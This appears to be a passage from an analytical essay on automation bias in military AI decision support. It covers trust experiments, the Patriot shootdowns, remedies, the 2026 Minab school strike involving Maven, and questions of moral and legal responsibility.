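People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those in the middle, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The estimate for the most knowledgeable and experienced group is based on few people, since the average score for knowledge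 and experience was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice was wrong, so these rates measure how much people relied on the AI but not whether they were right to do so.

Two smaller results matter more for a headquarters. Respondents who got every practice picture right switched to the AI's answer 20 per cent of the time when it was described as well tested and 16 per cent when it was described as poorly tested. Those who got none right switched more than 25 per cent of the time, whichever description they had read. People seem to use information about a machine's reliability when they can do the task themselves, which is another reason to worry about officers losing the skill. People also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they were least able to check the AI's answer.

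### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good reliance from bad, using only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the answer against a guide.

Of all rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjustments for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), whereas the young members of the public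 changed theirs about equally often for both (11.7 against 11.4 per cent).

The cadets' military education may explain this, but they differed from the public in other ways. They scored 77 per cent in practice compared with the public's 52, they had volunteered, and they took part three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences and say they can't prove what caused the gap.

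Kahn and colleagues' finding about rejection needs more caution. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, which makes aversion look far more common than automation bias. But the analysis counted 1,592 rounds for the public, close to the 1,560 expected if it included every easy round with AI advice for all 702 people (702 × 5 × 4/9). That count would include rounds in which a person's first answer already matched the advice, and keeping that answer isn't rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

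The rates of automation bias in the aircraft experiments are low compared with others in the literature. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. The set-up probably accounts for some of the difference. People in the aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, and in the easier rounds they could check the advice within seconds. A staff officer who receives a finished plan has not committed to an answer beforehand or checked the plan.

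The experiments also did not test novel situations, which matter most here. Respondents were told that the well-tested adviser had been trained for the conditions it faced, which would be false in a novel situation. The experiments could not measure errors of omission, because respondents could revise an answer only when advice appeared. They did not use a language model, which can give a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

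### What senior officers say they would trust

Lushenko studied stated trust instead of behaviour. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. Each read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army uses in a large war against a powerful enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilians it killed, the soldiers it saved, and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to 0–1.

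The highest level of civilian deaths lowered officers' trust in AI by 0.31, by far the largest effect. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09, and international regulation raised it by about the same amount. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. Their trust did not change when an adversary such as China or Russia had adopted the same technology.

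Lushenko concludes that the officers do not defer to machines uncritically, and their answers fit that conclusion. But each description gave the number of civilians killed and soldiers who survived, which a commander doesn't know when making the decision. An officer could answer every question sensibly and still fail to notice a wrong recommendation during an operation.

### Advice with a blind spot

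Medical experiments come closer to testing how people respond to a machine that fails on one kind of case. In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The team also built models with a deliberate flaw, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

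AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes the same imbalance in tests that pair people with strong, mediocre and poor AI. The AI's help either improved people's performance slightly or made it much worse, and even experts often had trouble recognising the AI's mistakes and recovering from them.

The reliance calculation was therefore based on a favourable assumption about the officer, that she would still be right on 60 per cent of new cases after reading the machine's answer. If a wrong answer lowered her accuracy by 11 percentage points, as in the hospital experiment, she would be right on 49 per cent. Switching perfectly would then gain less than half a percentage point instead of a full one.

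### Patriot

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence system, is an example from combat. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its decision cycle as observe, orient, decide, act. The radar detects and classifies an object, and the crew should then add outside information, judge whether the object is hostile and apply the rules of engagement.

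Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in a sky cluttered with friendly and enemy aircraft as well as missiles, where misidentification is much more likely. Early studies found the logic too brittle for these conditions, by which Hawley means that it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode.

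The Gulf War of 1991 made the Army more willing to trust Patriot's automatic mode. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to direct each shot, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none, and the Army came home proud of the system. It then cut the experience and training of its crews and kept relying on automatic mode, trusting the system in much more varied airspace because of its record against Scuds. Hawley described the danger in a 1992 paper, and more than a decade later an investigator told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

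On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that their computer had identified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Both of the jet's crew members died, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts. The rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence. A prime cause was a failure in the jet's identification equipment, which answers radio queries from friendly forces, according to Aviation Week's *Tornado shoot-down lesson*. An enemy missile would not have answered either, so the lack of a reply could not show the Patriot crew that the computer was wrong.

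Commanders then kept launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that the system could remain in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. The next shootdown happened under this rule. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered his batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But a ready launcher fires when the system is in automatic mode, and one did. The interceptor's seeker found an American F-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor destroyed it. Hawley counts only 11 engagements in the campaign, including these two shootdowns.

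He says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, having drilled them in procedures and encouraged them to trust the system without question. The term "automation bias" is therefore slightly misleading, since it suggests a lapse by the individual. Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction. If an organisation's procedures instruct people to trust a machine more than its accuracy warrants, the people who wrote them are at fault.

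After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force, which controlled the batteries, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. A ballistic missile leaves little time to ask for permission, so Patriot was effectively out of the war. In about two weeks, the command had gone from always trusting the machine to never trusting it. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the second policy would have done.

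### Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job at sea. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the two and concludes that services can use the same kind of technology very differently. Doctrine, training and certification can create or reduce automation bias in an organisation. Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Hawley's report, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that Aegis crews set the conditions for automatic firing themselves and adapt them to each mission. Writing such a rule requires an officer to think in advance about when it shouldn't apply.

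The contrast does not show how much of the difference comes from training. Ships and land batteries operate in different airspace, with different crews and missions, and the Navy could learn from its own Vincennes disaster. CSET also warns that mishaps remain possible even in a service that works hard to prevent them.

### Remedies

Engineers often propose that software explain its advice, and the hospital experiment tested this by showing some clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Explanations helped a little when the model was good, raising the gain from 2.9 to 4.4 points. With a flawed model, the clinicians still did 9.1 points worse than they had without help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people question and independently verify the advice. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can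 increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. If software explained an air-base plan by listing fuel, distance and parking, the explanation would be accurate but would not make the trap any easier to see.

Showing the machine's uncertainty looks more promising. In the reliance example, if the machine showed 98 per cent confidence on familiar cases and 40 on new ones, the officer would know exactly when to rely on it. In an experiment published in 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing a model's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was likely to be right. It didn't make their joint decisions more accurate, because that also requires people to know something the model doesn't. The displayed confidence also has to be accurate on new cases, and the Air Force's target recogniser stayed 90 per cent confident when it was usually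 wrong. A machine that abstains when it is unsure must also be able to detect the cases it is likely to get wrong.

Other designs make people think before they accept an answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people a simulated AI that suggested healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation, these designs together reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but did not end it. The most effective designs were also the least popular, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy hard thinking.

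If a staff wrote a full plan before looking at the software's version, it would lose the time it had hoped to save. An officer could instead spend a minute writing a short estimate of what the enemy is trying to do before the recommendation appears. She may then cling to her own answer, since people who have committed to an answer can reject good advice as well as bad. For routine supply, the extra rejections would probably outweigh the benefit, but for a strike the tenfold costs in the table favour the estimate.

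Pauses that demand only a click are much weaker. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often halted with obscure error messages and asked the operator to "press P to proceed". Operators pressed the key dozens or hundreds of times a day, until it meant nothing to them. In one case an operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. The standby rule for Patriot did create a real pause, but it failed because nobody had made sure that the person ending it knew what the next order would set off. A useful pause comes rarely and requires the officer to answer a question that can't be answered without looking at the evidence.

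Red teams, groups assigned to challenge a plan, are a standard military answer to overconfidence. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want them to challenge machine-backed plans, and also recommend written accounts of the commander's reasoning and logs of suspected bias. They did not test these measures. Research on group decisions gives some reason for caution, since Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who truly disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than one playing devil's advocate. A red team that queries the same software as the planners may have no grounds to disagree, so it needs its own reports, or at least members who formed their view before they saw the machine's output.

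A small experiment directly supports training people with planted errors. In 2008 Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked the program's advice more thoroughly than the others, although still not completely. The Army did something similar after 2003, when it added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar errors still occur in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events depart from the script.

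His observation suggests that planted errors mostly teach people to catch errors of the kind they have seen. Instructors would need to keep changing what goes wrong and include many correct recommendations. A crew that found a fault in every second training case might learn to overrule the machine in far more than 8 per cent of familiar cases, the limit for the officer in the example. So instructors should count the good advice that trainees reject as well as the bad advice they accept. Hawley calls for training on "tough cases" over a long period, but says the Army's normal rotation moves operators to other jobs before they become truly proficient.

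## The strike on the Minab school, February 2026

The mistake behind the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab was about ten years old, and several people had had a chance to correct it. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, had seconds to notice that a computer had misidentified an aircraft.

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. The fullest account of how this happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which carries a Bloomberg investigation from September. It reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby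 clinic. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Amnesty International gives the same total, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most public information about how the school became a target comes from satellite pictures, which anyone can check, and from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

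### An entry nobody corrected

The school stands on land that was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show when the school was separated from the base. The dates below come from a Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), from CNN's reporting as relayed in Romanian by Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, and from the Bloomberg investigation.

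| Date | What the images show | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School building and base in one compound | Antena 3 |
| 2015–16 | A wall between them, and separate entrances | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Los Angeles Times |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people, apparently playing in the yard | Antena 3 |

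This is the firmest part of the story, because three news organisations examined the images and broadly agree about them.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each location has a number and one office responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the office responsible for Minab was probably either the agency or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

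At least one analyst saw the change. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg report, says the analyst wrote remarks about the site in a digital tool not linked to the official target database, and commanders never received them. One anonymous source dates the remarks to 2019. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the entry.

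Bloomberg cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials were using images not updated in seven years. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that those images did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the table, since images from about 2019 should already show the wall and the painted yard. The officials may have had older or poorer images than the account suggests, or may have looked at good ones without comparing them with those from 2013.

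The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. Its more automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the old system is still the authoritative one under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026. The problem also predates the current software. In the mid-2010s some of the entries for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and when relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, analysts needed more than a year to update the critical targets there, far longer than the planners of the Iran campaign had.

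### The rush before the first day

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left less time to settle the target list. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

According to CNN's sources, analysts tried to update thousands of entries before the bombing began. They started with the targets they considered most dangerous to American forces, mostly mobile ones, and did not get to many of the fixed sites in time, including the one at Minab.

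This order is easy to defend because a mobile launcher's recorded position may be useless within a day, so an attacker must update it to hit the launcher. A building's coordinates stay correct for decades, which makes an old entry look usable. At Minab the coordinates were probably correct, and the missiles struck the building they were aimed at, but the building's use had changed.

The target development platform displayed warnings that some of the intelligence was years old and needed checking, and a senior officer had to approve such a target before it joined the list. According to three anonymous sources, senior commanders set these warnings aside. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) quotes one source as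 calling the intelligence "obviously old info". Central Command declined to comment, and American officials have neither confirmed nor denied the account.

If the account is right, a person was in the loop at the right point and had been told what was wrong. Nobody has reported how many targets carried the warning. If hundreds did, an officer in a hurry would have learned little from any one warning, much as the radiotherapy operators stopped reading the messages on their machine. The decision to go ahead is much harder to explain if only a dozen did.

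Another check that could have caught the mistake is target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this step for the opening day of a campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Central Command reviewed targets beforehand, but that it is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting.

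The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams were the other check. They map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is likely to be there, and suggest less risky ways to strike. The Biden administration built them up after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. About 200 people once did this work, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut their number by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of the posts.

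No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blame both the cuts and a separate decision to leave the group out of planning. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. The officials could not tell whether one would have raised doubts about this target. It seems likely enough, since a specialist mapping the base's surroundings would have been looking for schools, and this one operated openly.

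A check for civilian use takes much less work than a full update. Suppose an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare a new satellite picture with an old one and look up the address on a public map. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts. The figures are invented and the estimate depends on recent pictures being available, but it suggests that a headquarters could have had time for the check even in a hurry.

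### What Maven did, and what officers expected of it

The Minab entry, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, went into the Maven Smart System with the other candidates. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list because it can disrupt shipping in the Persian Gulf, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Staff had once taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check them against the aims of an operation, but with Maven much of this work took several minutes. This account comes from people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who spoke anonymously, but it fits the Post's March report that Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.

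The same officials say that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven. They expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. This would be automation bias, specifically an error of omission. The officials do not say whether the officers who handled the Minab target shared this expectation.

A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people who know its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides. At Minab, officers may have relied on the software for something Palantir had never promised, even if it worked as the company said it would.

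CNN's sources say warnings about old intelligence existed, whereas Bloomberg's describe people waiting for warnings that never came. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in the platform where analysts developed targets but not in Maven, where planners worked with the finished list. Planners would then have seen no difference between an outdated entry that a senior officer had approved and any other target. No published account establishes whether this happened.

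Since the strike, Palantir has given Maven functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. According to one person familiar with the work, the functions have already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, a secondary report, says Central Command has also tightened its procedures and widened its use of AI to verify intelligence. The new functions will help when contrary evidence is in a connected system, but the analyst's remarks were not in one. Officers may also give unflagged targets even less attention than before, because they now have good reason to expect problems to be flagged.

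### People or software

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a very different explanation. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the thousands of people who build target lists before a war. They thought the compound had probably been on such a list for years, and said the AI in use mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. In their view, software would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the satellite pictures or a simple internet search could have prevented it. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

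Bloomberg and Albergotti both attribute the original error to people, but they differ over whether software contributed to what followed. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know because they had worked on the inquiry, while Albergotti published several weeks before its findings reached Central Command in April. His sources' view that AI played little part with fixed targets also conflicts with reports from Bloomberg and the Post that Maven ranked those targets.

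Bloomberg's account also warrants caution, because its sources could share only part of what they knew, and officers under investigation may find it convenient to put some of the blame on a machine. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the building had not been on a target list before Maven was involved. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing published establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

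The software in use in February had the school's old label and, with that label, recommended the school as a target. Software can spot such a school, and Palantir's later changes support that claim. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, blamed earlier failures. He told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. He said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

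### The inquiry and the United Nations

American officers seem to have known quickly what had happened. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that the first two stages of the usual damage assessment pointed to the United States within a week. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the school was hit during an attack on the base next door, and that officers at Central Command had made the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, asked an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate, and the general submitted his findings in April.

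The third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all available intelligence, had not begun by early July. One of Cohen's sources called this damage control. A US official replied that the outside inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years.

President Trump first blamed Iran. In May, Cooper linked the impact to an American strike in testimony to the House of Representatives. In July, Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened, though he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

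In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible for the strike and to regard it as a war crime. The mission said that American forces had failed in their duty to check the target as thoroughly as they could, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. A senior administration official, asked about the strike, cited the continuing investigation and said that the United States does not target civilians.

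The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the congressional elections. A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it. That deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the inquiry is still under way, although officials have described it as all but complete for months. On 27 November, after the elections, ABC Color reported that the findings were still unpublished. That week a court in Tehran held the first hearing in a civil case that victims' relatives brought against the United States.

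### An old picture in a fast cycle

The Minab strike is closer to what Boyd meant by a failure of orientation. A report that did not fit the accepted picture existed for years, but no one used it to revise that picture. The situation was not novel in the sense that matters for planning software, because analysts knew what schools look like from above and one of them had recognised the change.

Having more time had not protected the school either. The staff had years to correct its entry between 2019 and 2026, but the error was missed in several reviews. The Kabul strike of 2021 is another reason not to blame speed or software alone. American officers there watched an aid worker's car for hours, with live pictures and no outdated list, and still mistook it for part of the attack they were expecting.

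Speed does matter because it increases the number of targets. Suppose one in 500 fixed sites in a target database has become civilian without anyone noticing. A list of 50 such targets has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of these sites (1 − 0.998⁵⁰). A list of 1,000 has an 86 per cent chance, and will include two on average. A staff that uses software to strike more targets will therefore hit more schools and clinics unless it also checks each target better than before.

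Rushing also gained less at Minab than it would have against a moving launcher. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets differs from haste in combat, "especially when the operations are launched by choice". The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a good reason to strike missile sites and headquarters all at once. But a building on the edge of a naval base would not have moved, so the planners could have waited until the next morning and had someone check a new photograph first.

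## Who answers for an error

The Pentagon has not said whose job it was to ask for that photograph. The office that kept the database entry, the planners who built the list and the senior officer who approved the target could each have asked for it, and each could say that someone else was better placed to do so. Large organisations have always spread decisions among many people, but software adds more people to each decision, including some who wrote code years earlier, and makes it harder to establish what any of them knew.

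### Knowledge and control

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for blaming someone. The person must have known what she was doing, or been able to find out with reasonable care, and must have had enough control to act differently. A driver whose brakes fail without warning meets neither condition, but one who has heard them grinding for a month meets both, because she could have gone to a garage.

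An officer who works with software often receives a conclusion without the steps that led to it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that she may be applying the law to a picture of the situation that she cannot test. For example, she may know which buildings she must not attack but not know that the building she is looking at is one of them.

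A commander can lose some control even if she keeps the final word, because the software has already left some options off her list. A second essay in War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap". E-International Relations (2022) compares a decision to a recipe, in which using chilli powder instead of nutmeg changes the meal before anyone eats it.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible, because one of them designed its behaviour or controls it. A machine that learns in use follows rules that neither of them wrote or can predict, so neither has the control that blame requires. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

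Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He held that a side can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. In his view, programmers who disclosed the weapon's limits have passed the risk to the buyer, and the commander cannot fairly answer for choices she could not predict. He argued that nobody can punish the machine in a way that matters, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, and compared them to child soldiers, who also make choices they cannot fairly be held responsible for.

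With decision support, a person approves each action, but an officer who cannot check a recommendation meets the conditions for blame only weakly, even if she signs off on it. Matthias's argument applies less well to a planning tool that its developers freeze before delivery, because testers can examine the exact version that the staff will use.

Critics of the responsibility gap have looked for responsible people earlier in the chain of decisions. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that those who set the conditions for an autonomous weapon's use share responsibility for what it does. A commander who knowingly sends an erratic weapon into a village takes a reckless risk, and people routinely blame each other for such risks. The argument is convincing in her case, but less so when the tool has been right 98 per cent of the time and the commander has no sign that today is different.

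Institutions and states can also answer for errors. An air force can explain what happened, compensate the victims and change its procedures even if no single member did anything blameworthy. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) separate culpability from the duty to explain oneself to those affected and to the public. An institution can meet that duty without finding a culprit. Some relatives of the dead will still want a person to blame, and in a true accident there may be none. A headquarters that routinely causes such harms is harder to excuse, because somebody chose to run it that way.

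### The operator as crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the wrong person often gets blamed for a failure. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which many accounts stressed operator error. The operators thought a valve was closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but this meant only that the valve had received the command to close.

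The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position, since they had followed the training the Army gave them. But Elish's idea should not automatically excuse operators. An operator close to the failure is also partly to blame if they ignored a plain warning. Officers can also wrongly blame the computer when it is convenient. An inquiry can guard against both mistakes by establishing what each person knew at the time, which requires records.

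### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" became a slogan in the debate on autonomous weapons around 2013, and most people who used it did not define it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

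Pressing a button does not by itself satisfy either condition. A well-designed missile defence might satisfy both without anyone approving each shot, if it responds to everything that matters in its narrow task and an officer who understands it set the criteria for firing. The program at the river would fail the tracking condition because it did not take into account which way the trucks were driving, which mattered.

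The conditions have a weakness in novel situations, because a system can track only the facts that its designers gave it a way to represent. The ambulance vehicle in the mission-command example tracked journey time well but would have delivered its patient to a captured hospital. A system may therefore appear to meet the tracking condition until a fact it cannot represent becomes important. The tracing condition can still hold at that point if someone understood the limits of what the system represented.

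### One wrong recommendation, five people

Suppose an army sells surplus green trucks to civilians in spring, as in the earlier example of distribution shift. In June a detector flags five green trucks near an ammunition depot and labels them military with 94 per cent confidence. A planning tool recommends a strike, an officer approves it, and the bombs kill eleven farm workers on their way to the harvest.

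| Person | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner, who keeps the vehicle labels | That the army was selling trucks, from an embassy report in another system | The label, or a notice to everyone using it |
| Vendor, who built the detector | That it judges shape and colour, and learned from images taken before the sale | The manual, and an alert for labels nobody has reviewed recently |
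| Analyst, who passed the target on | That the people in the trucks carried tools, from the drone video | Whether the target went forward |
| Approving officer | That army trucks there usually moved at night, if she had asked | Whether the strike went ahead |
| Commander | That nobody had tested the detector in that province | Where the staff used it, for which vehicles, and how long they had to review its output |

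The data owner was best placed to know about the sale, which was the decisive fact, but had no part in the strike. The vendor could not have known about the sale, although it knew that the detector could not register one. The analyst had the best evidence on the day but perhaps four minutes to review it. The approving officer saw a label and a high percentage, and an inquiry that started with the last signature would examine her decision first.

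Small changes to the story change who is to blame. If the embassy report was in the analyst's inbox, he failed to read it. If the vendor saw the detector confuse army and civilian trucks in a test and kept quiet, it deceived its customer. If a staff lawyer asked the commander to limit the tool to tanks and launchers, which farmers don't own, and the commander refused in order to strike more targets, the commander took a known risk with other people's lives. The original story has no obvious wrongdoer, but the commander is still the only one of the five who controlled the conditions under which the other four worked.

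Drinkall compared language models and concluded that choosing one also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The official who bought the detector is therefore a sixth person who may have to answer for an error.

### How long a review can take

Whether the analyst should have noticed the tools depends on how long he had. War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That assumes one team examines the targets one after another, day and night, but a large headquarters would have several teams and so more time for each decision.

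Suppose a review team consists of an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer, who examine each target together. Four teams are on duty at any time, in two 12-hour shifts, and each shift spends nine hours on reviews and the rest on briefings, meals and handovers. The 24 people provide 4 × 18 × 60, or 4,320, team-minutes a day. The table shows how many of these minutes each target would get at several daily target loads. The last column shows how many teams must be on duty to give each target 20 minutes, the time assumed earlier for comparing an old and a new picture of a site.

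| Targets a day | Where the load comes from | Minutes per target with four teams | Teams needed for 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Rough capacity before Maven | 43 | 2 |
| 342 | Average over 38 days of the Iran campaign | 13 | 7 |
| 500 | 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | First day of the campaign | 4.3 | 19 |

The figures for 100 and 500 targets come from Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). It cites a report that Maven raised the number of targets tenfold and a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief about the 2,000 targets. The team size and hours are invented, and nobody outside the command knows the real figures.

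Four minutes may be enough to review a launcher that a drone is watching, but it is too short to discover that a database entry is wrong. Nineteen teams in two shifts would need 114 people. That is many lawyers, but few people compared with the force that carries out the strikes. The staff could also have started earlier, since four teams reviewing the first day's thousand targets over two weeks would have an hour for each.

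Human Rights Watch cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person nominated by a system called Lavender, often checking only that the target was male. One officer reportedly described himself as a rubber stamp. An officer who reviews targets this quickly has formal control but almost no opportunity to learn about them, so he is a natural candidate for Elish's crumple zone.

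### What the law requires

Most of the relevant law predates the software. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations.

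That definition gives weight to urgency, so it matters who caused the urgency. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that shortens its own time for checking cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. It also argues that a force must know how a system behaves to foresee its effects, and that testing it on the battlefield is too late. These are an advocacy group's readings of the law, and a government could reply that the need for surprise made the haste legitimate, at least for targets that posed an immediate threat.

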